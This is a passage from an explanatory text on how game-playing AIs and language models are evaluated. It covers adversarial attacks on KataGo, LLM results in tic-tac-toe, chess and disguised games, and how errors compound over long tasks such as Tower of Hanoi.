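In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program just to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The program first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. The researchers blocked this with a rule about passing and trained the program again.

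The new attacker exploited a mistake KataGo makes with groups of stones. In Go, a player captures a group by filling all the empty points next to it. The attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans, the attacker won 95.7% of 1,052 games. At ten million positions per move, which could take over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

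The attacker played Go so poorly that it lost even to human amateurs. Yet it beat KataGo, which beats amateurs, so the three form a cycle like those Czarnecki and colleagues found among game strategies. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick from the attacker's games. Using it without a computer's help, the researcher beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in over 90% of games, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

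KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then stopped winning, but began winning again after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested a later version of this defence and two other defences. They trained an attacker against each defended program, which examined 65,536 positions per move in these games.

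| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Adding ring positions to the training games | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an attacker and then a defender | 42% |
| Replacing KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the type that most language models use | 78% |

After the nine rounds, the defended program beat nearly all the earlier attackers. A separately trained attacker won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Training against a known attack was effective and took little compute, but none of the defences stopped new attacks. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring, and people can easily learn to defend against all of them.

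The transformer also failed, which suggests that KataGo's original type of network was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program trained this way meets only opponents that play as it does, so it may never learn to handle positions they avoid. Stockfish's tests have a similar limitation. Games as large as chess and Go require a deliberate search for hidden weaknesses.

### Questions to ask about a machine

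These questions apply outside games as well:

1. Is the answer stored? Test the machine on cases that are not in its tables or training data, and find out how many of the test cases are.
2. Does the machine search? Reduce the number of possibilities it may examine, or the time it has, and measure how much worse it gets.
3. Which part does the work? Test each part alone where possible, then remove or replace one part at a time. Compare versions at the same stage of training, with a test easy enough to distinguish a weak machine from a useless one.
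4. What help did it have? List the tools it uses while working separately from the experts or programs that supplied its training data.
5. What would a new task require? Changing a list of rules may take minutes, while a new network may need months of training and an expert to learn from.
6. Has anyone tried to make it fail? Average results against ordinary opponents are not enough. After each repair, train a new attacker as well as repeating the old attack.

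## Testing language models on small and large games

Researchers learn how a language model plays a game mostly by changing the game and seeing how the results change. The model is not designed for one particular game, and it has no table of positions or handwritten scoring function to inspect.

A harness is the software that connects the model to the game. It describes each position in text, reads the model's reply and decides what happens after an illegal move. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can choose how much effort a model puts into this. Testers measure output length in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Changing the harness or the effort can affect a score more than changing the model does.

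### Tic-tac-toe, Nim and Connect Four

Besides their three leading models, Rada and Lisý tested six smaller ones on tic-tac-toe and Nim. Every model played 100 games of tic-tac-toe against each of three opponents, moving first in half the games. One opponent moved at random, one used Monte Carlo tree search with 1,000 samples per move, and one played perfectly. The researchers counted how often a model chose a best move, leaving out positions where every legal move was equally good. These are the results against the perfect opponent.

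| Model | Best moves | Draws | Losses | Illegal or unreadable move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 76 | 22 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1% | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2% | 84 | 16 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 (leading) | 95.7% | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (leading) | 98.1% | 96 | 4 | 0 |
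| Gemini 3.1 Pro (leading) | 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Only Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded if success means never losing. It lost none of its 300 games against the three opponents. Rada and Lisý describe all three leading models as near-optimal, but this overstates how well GLM-5.2 played, since it lost as many games to the perfect player as Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did. GPT-5.4 even lost one game to the random player.

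A weaker opponent was not always easier to play against. GPT-OSS made an illegal or unreadable move in 23 games against the tree search, compared with 8 against the perfect player. Rada and Lisý suggest that the tree search's occasional mistakes led to unusual positions that were rare in the model's training data.

The models did better at Nim. The researchers used piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7, and whoever took the last object lost. The binary rule still works in this version, with a change near the end. The second player can force a win from this start, and all three leading models won all 50 of their games as second player against the perfect opponent. Even GPT-5 nano chose a best move 95.5% of the time. Rada and Lisý think a short calculation suits language models better than looking for lines on a grid. Nim may also have been easier because it was smaller, with only 384 possible arrangements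 of these piles compared with 5,478 positions in tic-tac-toe.

Only the three leading models played Connect Four, with ten games against each opponent. All three beat the random player every time, but none won a game against a tree search with 5,000 samples per move. In those games, Gemini made an average of 13.9 moves, GPT-5.4 made 10.9 and GLM-5.2 made 6.2.

Ten games are enough to show that the search program was stronger, but not by how much. A model that wins a quarter of its games on average has about a 6% chance of winning none of ten. A perfectly played game lasts until the 41st counter, so Rada and Lisý conclude that the models already go wrong in the opening. That conclusion fits GLM-5.2 better than Gemini, whose games typically lasted until the board was more than half full.

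### The same game in disguise

A model trained on a lot of text about tic-tac-toe might have memorized good moves instead of working them out. To test this, Rada and Lisý rewrote the rules so that the game looked different but offered exactly the same choices. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the numbers can be arranged in a magic square, where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15.

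| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Exactly eight sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 add up to 15, and they are the eight lines of this grid. Claiming 5 is the same as taking the centre, and a player who holds 2 and 5 threatens to win with 8.

A harder version adds 5 to every number, so the winning total becomes 30. Another version is a story about crossing a river 15 units wide in three jumps of different lengths. The researchers also read summaries of the models' reasoning to see how often the models named tic-tac-toe. The table shows five of the nine models.

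| Model | Best moves, ordinary game | Total of 15 | Total of 30 | River story | Named the game, total of 30 | Named the game, river story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0% | 88.8% | 78.5% | 84.4% | 42% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 70.3% | 26% | 19% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9% | 100% | 98.6% | 72.1% | 63% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 44% | 71% |
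| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% | 98% |

Memory of ordinary tic-tac-toe positions cannot be the whole explanation. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the game in only about a quarter of the summaries when the total was 30, yet it almost always found a best move. The evidence is weaker for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually recognised the game. It could have translated each position back into tic-tac-toe and recalled a move. The naming rates are minimum estimates of how often the models recognised the game, because a model can recognise a game without mentioning it.

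Rada and Lisý conclude that performance is largely the same across the disguises. That is true of the leading models, but the river story made Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's error rate nearly seven times as high as in the ordinary game. When the total was 30, the model named tic-tac-toe almost as rarely as it did in the river story but played very well. Failure to recognize the game therefore doesn't explain the errors, and the difficulty seems to come from the story itself.

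None of the nine models did worse with a total of 15 than in the ordinary game, and most did better. Rada and Lisý point out that magic squares are a well-known puzzle, which may be one reason. Adding three numbers may also be easier for a language model than finding a line in a grid written as text, which would explain why several models did better even with the unfamiliar total of 30.

The models used more tokens when the game was disguised. GPT-5.4 averaged 807 tokens per move in the ordinary game and 3,588 in the river story. In the ordinary game, GPT-5 nano chose a best move 73.1% of the time at low effort and 88.0% at high effort, which used seven times as many tokens.

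The harness had a larger effect. Rada and Lisý adapted an existing system that stores a model's past experience and used it with GPT-5 nano against the perfect tic-tac-toe player, leaving the model's weights unchanged throughout. The first version drew no games because most ended in invalid moves or replies the software could not read. Stricter formats and a better-organised memory raised the draw rate to 81.8%. Having the model review its moves after each game and write general rules for itself raised it to 86.8%.

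### Chess, from random opponents to strong engines

In 2025 most language models could not reliably beat a chess player that moved at random. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025) tested 44 models in 30 games each against such a player. Before each move, a model could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves, and it had three attempts to give a valid reply. Models without extended reasoning won an average of 0.7% of their games and lost 71.9% by failing to follow the instructions.

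Qwen2.5-Max never failed to follow the instructions, but it drew 29 of its 30 games, most of which ran to about the limit of 100 moves per side. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and OpenAI's o3 at medium effort won all 30. At low effort, o3 played a chess engine set to play weakly and earned a rating of about 758 on a scale based on Chess.com ratings.

Bhaskar and colleagues reported far higher results in their 2026 paper on QUEEN, the program that explains its chess moves. They rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 on a scale based on Lichess ratings. Each model played 32 games against eight engines rated from 1978 to 2865, and every game started from one of two standard openings. The models received each position in FEN, a standard text notation that records where every piece stands, along with earlier positions from the game, but no list of legal moves.

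Against these opponents, a rating of 2201 corresponds to scoring about 10 points out of 32. With so few games, the margin of error is about 175 rating points either way, using Kolasani and colleagues' method. Gemini's lead of 130 rating points over Sol could therefore be due to chance.

A public leaderboard, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, covers newer models. It uses engines with fixed ratings as reference points.

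| Model and effort | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal on first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.4, high | 1148 | 956–1339 | 30 | 99.7% |

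The rating for Gemini 3.1 Pro is close to Bhaskar and colleagues' figure, but the rating for GPT-5.6 Sol is 484 points below theirs. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap that large, so some difference between the two tests probably affected Sol much more than Gemini. The results don't clearly show that the newest models are stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the interval for Gemini 4 Carbon covers most of the same range.

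### Why one model has ratings of 2201 and 1149

The website ChessBench rated Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149 in July 2026, according to *ChessBench* (2026), an analysis of the site's results written by the language model Claude. That was the highest rating on the site, but it is 1,052 points below the one in the QUEEN paper.

Part of the gap may come from the scales. According to the notes to the *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, which continues the 2025 tests, Elo ratings from different groups of players are not comparable. Gemini's 2178 on the Lichess-based leaderboard converts to a FIDE rating of about 2040, and GPT-6 Astra's 1996 converts to about 1763. Converting between two large groups of human players therefore changes these ratings by about 140 to 230 points, far less than the gap. A scale that isn't tied to human ratings could differ by any amount, and the analysis does not explain what ChessBench's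 ratings are tied to.

Penalties for illegal moves could account for much more. ChessBench calculates a "coherence" score by multiplying the share of moves that are legal by the share of games with no illegal move. Gemini scored 0.81, so at most 19% of its games contained an illegal move. If it forfeited 19% of its games, its apparent rating would fall by only about 70 points against equal opponents. The drop would be much larger against much weaker opponents, because Gemini could average at most 0.81 points a game. The Elo formula converts that average into a lead of about 250 points, so even a perfect player with the same forfeits would be rated only about 1150 against opponents rated 900.

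Letting a model retry after an illegal move removes much of this penalty. The Lichess-based leaderboard counts how many moves are legal on the first attempt, which implies that a model can try again. Even if 99.7% of first attempts are legal, about one in nine forty-move games would include an illegal one. Depending on the harness, that attempt might lose the game or only cause a minor delay.

A list of legal moves can also help. According to the analysis, a Claude Opus model made legal moves 8% of the time without a list and 73% with one. But Bhaskar and colleagues didn't give Gemini a list either, so the lack of one can't by itself explain why Gemini's rating was so much lower on ChessBench.

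Changing how much a model reasons can produce a gap just as large. On the Lichess-based leaderboard, the earlier Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1963 at high effort (51 games) and 623 at medium effort (34 games). More effort does not always help, since GPT-5.6 Sol is rated slightly lower at its highest setting than at the one below. If a rating is given without the effort setting, readers may greatly overestimate or underestimate how well the model plays at the setting they have in mind.

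The *ChessBench* analysis argues that language models play weakly because they lose track of the board, but the site's figures do not fit this explanation well. GPT-5.4 had the best coherence score, 0.915, but was rated 120 points below Gemini. Models lost games through illegal moves, but avoiding them was not enough to make a model strong.

### Is the smaller game harder for Gemini?

Gemini 3.1 Pro plays chess at about the level of a strong club player, but it won none of its ten games of Connect Four against a fairly simple search program. These results don't show that the model is better at chess, the larger game, because its opponents in the two games had very different relative strengths.

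If the Connect Four program were 400 Elo points stronger than Gemini, Gemini would average about 0.09 points a game. If no games were drawn, it would have nearly a 40% chance of losing all ten. In the chess test, the strongest engine was over 600 points stronger than Gemini, so Gemini would probably have won none of ten games against it. Rada and Lisý did not measure how well people do against the Connect Four program, so the two games have no common scale.

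The tests show that strength at chess doesn't guarantee a win in a much smaller game against a program that chooses its moves by random sampling. Ten losses are also weak evidence of a model's strength, since GPT-5.4 had the same Connect Four result as Gemini but is about 1,000 points weaker at chess on the Lichess-based leaderboard.

If Gemini really is better at chess, a plausible reason is that it saw more chess in training. Millions of chess games are available online, according to a chess column in The Spectator. The column also describes a contest between language models in which almost every game began with the Sicilian Defence, a popular and widely discussed opening, and the play was poor overall. There is probably much less text about good play in Connect Four.

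GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a model from 2023, supports this explanation. It has a rating of 1643 from 118 games on the *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* leaderboard, and long reasoning can't explain its strength because it does not reason before answering. GPT-4, from the same year, has a rating of 6, well below the 400 of a player who moves at random. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct may have learned from more game records, or the harness may have presented the game in a form closer to those records, but the ratings don't show which.

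Written notation could also affect how well a model plays. FEN gives a chess position in one compact line, and a chess move is written as its starting and ending squares. In Connect Four, a player has to notice vertical and diagonal lines across several rows of text. The improvement with the magic square suggests that presentation affects play, but Rada and Lisý disguised only tic-tac-toe and Nim and did not test this for Connect Four.

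Thinking time is a less convincing explanation for this difference. It strongly affects chess ratings, but both studies used high effort where the model offered that setting. They did not report how many tokens Gemini used per move in chess and in Connect Four, so it may still have used more on one game than the other.

### New chess positions

New positions are better than complete games for testing whether a model relies on positions it has seen before, because complete games often begin with familiar openings. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) consists of 100 positions that appear nowhere else. For each position, a program played the first six moves of a game at random, then let Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. Stockfish at full strength then picked out positions with a single best move that the weaker version had missed. Epoch removed positions where the best move was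 an obvious capture.

A model receives the position in FEN and can use up to a million tokens to find the move. When Epoch published the test in December 2025, the best score was below 40%. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol reached 64%, the highest of 55 results, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). It is hard to explain such a large improvement on new positions by memory of particular games, although models could still recognise familiar patterns.

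Five people each tried 20 of the puzzles without help from an engine.

| Player | Rating | Correct | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2400 | 75% | 2.0 minutes |
| B | 2035 | 75% | Not reported |
| C | 2265 | 50% | 3.2 minutes |
| D | 1700 | 47% | 6.5 minutes |
| E | 2000 (Chess.com) | 40% | 6.8 minutes |

Four of the ratings come from the US Chess Federation. Player D's score covers only 19 puzzles because Epoch accidentally revealed the answer to one of the 20. Together the five players solved 57 of 99, or 58%. The sample was slightly harder than the full set: AI models scored 5.4 percentage points lower on it on average. Sol therefore did about as well as this group, but worse than its two best members. Twenty puzzles are too few to rank the players, and B outscored C despite being rated 230 points lower.

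In October 2026 Epoch AI released a second version with the same kind of puzzle but a different harness. In the first version, some Claude models often used up their tokens without submitting a move, which counted as a wrong answer. The new harness prompts a model to continue if it reaches its own output limit, and requires an immediate answer if the full token budget runs out. Scores are broadly similar but not exactly comparable, so Epoch no longer shows the old ones. Sol's 64% is from the first version.

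### Games with unfamiliar rules

A model can also read a formal description of a game's rules and try to follow them exactly. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026) tested four models this way on 35 games. The models had to work out the next state of the game, list the legal moves, or follow several moves in a row, and a program checked their answers. The tests did not measure whether the models chose good moves.

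Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, gave an exactly correct next state 95.6% of the time on average and a complete list of legal moves 83.9% of the time. In chess, the figures were 85% and 15%. This complicates the claim in the ChessBench analysis that illegal moves show a failure to track the board, because a model can update the board correctly and still have trouble working out which moves are legal. Listing every legal move is also harder than finding one, so the 15% doesn't mean that most of the model's own moves would be illegal.

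Smaller versions of a game were sometimes no easier to follow. In two small versions of checkers, the starting description lists both black and white squares, but the rules carry only the black squares forward. In the formal language used for the rules, a fact disappears after a move unless the rules restate it. The models often kept the white squares, as common sense would suggest, and the checking program marked the whole state as wrong. In full checkers, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave every next state correctly. A lower score on the smaller boards could therefore come from how the rules were written rather than from the size of the board.

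The models made a similar mistake in a trading game called Farmers. Its written rules omit two restrictions that a sensible reader would expect, but the models followed those restrictions anyway. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly whether the description contained mistakes, it identified the omissions.

The structure of a game's rules partly predicted how well the models did. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do worse when rules depended on other rules through many levels (a correlation of −0.53). For the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, performance correlated most strongly with the number of rules for updating the game's state (−0.60). These correlations across 35 games are moderate and don't show that either feature causes the errors.

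Świechowski and colleagues also disguised the games by replacing meaningful names such as "cell" and "capture". This table shows how often two models gave an exactly correct state after five moves.

| Names in the rules | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% | 38.9% |
| Random strings | 64.3% | 7.9% |
| Numbered terms (term1, term2) | 58.3% | 8.3% |
| Unrelated dictionary words | 52.3% | 1.4% |

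Świechowski and colleagues describe the loss as mild, partly because many wrong answers were nearly right, but it is not mild for GPT-OSS if the whole state has to be correct. Both models did worst with unrelated words such as "chair", perhaps because the words' ordinary meanings interfered with the rules. Random strings have no such meanings and are easier to tell apart than numbered terms. A disguise can therefore add difficulties as well as remove familiar clues.

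ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score for GPT-6 Astra of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gives the higher figure.

With the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work remains available.

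| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Extra effort raised the score from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, but had almost no effect with the Provider Adapter. The measured value of thinking time therefore depends heavily on the harness. ARC Prize reports both scores because the standard harness lets readers compare models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it.

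About 500 members of the public had played the games earlier. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels. Its chess rating is 1996, so a model can learn small, unfamiliar games faster than most people and still be far from the best at chess. The ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed goals that people can reach, and a model that scores close to 100% has little room to show further skill.

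In another test, Astra could write and run code, and it built maze solvers, combat planners and other programs for particular games. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Similarly, a model that could run code might win at Connect Four by writing an alpha-beta search. This would show that it can write a program that plays the game, but not that it can play without one.

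Difficulty settings can matter as much as the choice of game. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading models win over 90% of games at the easiest setting of this card-based video game, but at most 20% at the hardest. A few months earlier, leading models could barely win at all.

### A test that separates the explanations

A better comparison would change one feature of a game at a time. Connect Four is a good place to start because the 89.6 GB table described earlier gives the result of every position. Testers could use the table to count best moves, as they did in tic-tac-toe, although Rada and Lisý considered the game too large for easy move-by-move checking.

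| Version | Example | What a lower score could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Known game | Ordinary Connect Four on seven columns and six rows | This is the score for comparison |
| Disguised game | Random names for the 42 spaces, with lists of which spaces are open and which sets of four win | The model relied on the familiar form, or found the new description hard to use |
| Resized game | The same rules on a larger board that a program can still solve | The model has trouble with more possibilities |
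| New game | The same board, but the first player to fill a two-by-two square wins | The model relied on known strategies for Connect Four |

The disguised version has to preserve every choice in the original game. An ordinary Connect Four board has 69 winning lines (24 horizontal, 21 vertical and 24 diagonal), so the disguised rules would list 69 winning sets. Before scoring any play, testers should ask the model to identify legal moves and completed sets in several positions. If it fails, it hasn't understood the description, and testers can learn little about its strategy from the moves it chooses. Testing a second disguise with different names would help show whether the wording of the first caused the failure.

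The model should have the same effort setting, token limit, access to earlier moves and number of attempts in every version. Either all versions should include a list of legal moves or none should. Testers should ban outside programs and report illegal moves separately from bad ones. They can measure the effect of notation by giving the known game in two text formats, and the effect of thinking by repeating all four versions at a second effort level.

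If a model chooses a best move 90% of the time, a fixed set of 400 positions for each version would measure that rate to within about three percentage points. The positions should be about equally difficult across versions, with similar shares of good moves, and should not include any where every move is equally good. A random player and some people should attempt them too. If people also find the disguised version much harder, a model's lower score on it is only weak evidence of memorisation.

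The models should also play complete games against search programs of several strengths, because a single opponent may be too strong or too weak to distinguish them. Testers should then repeat the whole set with a second harness. If a model does worse on the new game with one harness but not with the other, unfamiliar rules can't be the only cause.

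## Allowing for the length of a task

A model that chooses well on almost every move can still fail at a long task, because every move is another chance to make a mistake. The second player in tic-tac-toe makes at most four moves, while a chess player may make forty or more. An accuracy per move that is good enough for tic-tac-toe can therefore be far too low for chess.

### A chain of steps

Suppose a task has n steps, a machine gets each step right with probability p regardless of what happened before, and one mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting all n right is p^n. With p = 0.95, the machine completes a four-step task 81% of the time, but a forty-step task only 13% of the time.

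To complete forty moves without a mistake 90% of the time, a machine needs a p of 0.9^(1/40), or about 0.9974. That allows one mistake in about 380 moves instead of one in 20.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find how long a task can be before the success rate falls to a chosen level s:

n = ln(s) / ln(p).

The last column of the table uses s = 0.5.

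| Success per step | Over 4 steps | Over 40 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 1.5% | 7 |
| 95% | 81% | 13% | 14 |
| 99% | 96% | 67% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.6% | 96% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99.96% | 99.6% | 6,931 |

Raising a machine's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to its test score, but it lets the machine complete tasks ten times as long.

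*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) gives an example from tasks that models carry out by typing computer commands. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, their overall success rates were 47% and 16%. These figures fit p^n exactly because the averages are geometric means, which give the overall rate when multiplied out, so the fit doesn't show that the segments are independent.

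### Where the formula fails

Mistakes often cluster, and average accuracy doesn't show this. Suppose a chess program gets 95% of its moves right over many forty-move games. It might play 95% of the games perfectly and get every move wrong in the rest. Or it might play no game perfectly, because every game contains two positions of a kind that it always gets wrong. The formula (0.95 to the power of 40) gives 13% in both cases.

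Failures on the command-line tasks cluster somewhat. Six models attempted 90 of these tasks, and 29 were not passed by any model. If every task were equally hard and the models failed independently, the success rates in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* would imply no more than about 13 such tasks.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that a constant, independent error rate also fits repetitive tasks poorly. They tested three language models on eight tasks, including reversing lists, with about 200,000 prompts. They propose that small inaccuracies in how a model picks out the relevant parts of its text build up together until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong answer. Their formula has two adjustable numbers: r, a rate of noise, and q, roughly the number of ways to go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to

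accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. This table compares the two formulas when both give 50% at a length of 100.

| Length | p^n | Raju and Netrapalli's formula, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |

Under the second formula, a model looks almost perfect until shortly before it starts failing. The formula fitted most of the results well, but it deviated systematically in some tasks and failed completely in one.

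A machine may also be able to repair a mistake. If something reliably detects each wrong step and allows one fresh attempt, a success rate of 95% per step becomes 1 − 0.05², or 99.75%. The chance of completing forty steps then rises from 13% to 90%. These figures hold only if the second attempt is independent of the first, but a model that has misunderstood the position may repeat its mistake.

Some steps also matter much more than others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions in which only two changed anything outside the system. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Counting all 98 as equal chances of failure would be a poor way to estimate the risk.

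### Three kinds of mistake

In tic-tac-toe, a wrong move against a perfect player loses the game, but few positions allow one. The margins of error reported by Rada and Lisý imply that in 100 games, GPT-5 nano faced only about 200 positions where some moves were worse than others. It chose a best move in 88% of them. With two such positions per game, we would expect it to draw 0.88², or 77%, of its games, close to the 76 it drew. With four, we would expect only 60%.

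A slip in chess may do very little harm, because the opponent has to notice it and know how to exploit it. The opponent may also make a worse mistake later, as both players did in round nine of the 2026 title match. A player who is far ahead can often make several inaccurate moves and still win. The chance of playing forty best moves in a row is therefore a poor estimate of the chance of winning.

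The formula fits best when an illegal move forfeits the game, because one such error then ends the game however weak the opponent is. On the Lichess-based leaderboard, 98.2% of Claude Fable 5.2's first attempts at a move were legal. If its errors were independent, it would get through only 48% of forty-move games without forfeiting.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), started a long argument about what failure on long tasks means. It tested language models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the basic rules.

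| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one empty space | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with another agent unless their own is present | 11 for three pairs |
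| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones | Grows roughly in line with the number of blocks |

The number of moves needed to solve Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles with each added disk. To move n disks, a player moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the n − 1 back on top. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

The researchers tested each model 25 times on each puzzle size and checked every move with a program. Models that reason before answering did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but both fell to zero accuracy as the puzzles grew. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their output limits.

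The number of moves did not predict which puzzle would be harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. With ten disks, its first mistake often came around move 100, while in River Crossing it came after about four moves.

A single value of p can't describe both puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles, which corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate it would complete 93% of 11-move puzzles, yet the models' performance at River Crossing mostly collapsed at three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of River Crossing in training.

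The researchers also gave the models methods for solving Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and accuracy hardly changed. The Hanoi result suggests that the models had trouble carrying out a known method. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence of this, because the method was a trial-and-error search, so the models still had to find the right moves.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

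The best-known reply is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), much of it written by the language model Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The original paper included such puzzles and counted the models' answers as failures. The Blocks World instructions also asked for the shortest solution, which is much harder to find than just any solution, although the checking program accepted any correct one.

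Lawsen's other main argument concerned output limits. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens fits the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. Accuracy collapsed at around eight or nine disks, well below this limit, so Lawsen argued that models were stopping early rather than running out of room. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they usually succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

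Writing the program shows that a model can produce a correct method, which is widely published for this puzzle, but not that it can carry out 32,767 moves itself.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and the puzzles with more than 12 disks. They replied that models usually made a wrong move long before reaching any output limit, around move 100 of 1,023 with ten disks. This is good evidence against the limit as the main cause, but it doesn't rule out accumulated small errors. A machine that gets 99% of moves right has an even chance of making its first mistake within 69 moves, however long the puzzle is. A constant error rate is a weaker explanation for why Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten.

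Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They split Tower of Hanoi into short stages and gave the model the current arrangement of disks at the start of each. It still failed consistently with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

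Results on River Crossing were very different once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but had most trouble with five pairs in a boat for three. The larger puzzle has a simple method: two pairs cross, one pair returns, and this repeats until everyone is across. That takes 197 crossings, but no pair is ever separated, so no crossing needs careful thought. With a boat for three, pairs have to separate, and few sequences of moves work.

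### Carrying out a plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn. But without reasoning, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models tested, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

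Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers a model's history contained, the more mistakes it made at turn 100. Very large models stayed almost perfect when the history was correct, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, the effect disappeared, even if every earlier answer was wrong.

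They then gave reasoning models many words at once and found the largest number of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
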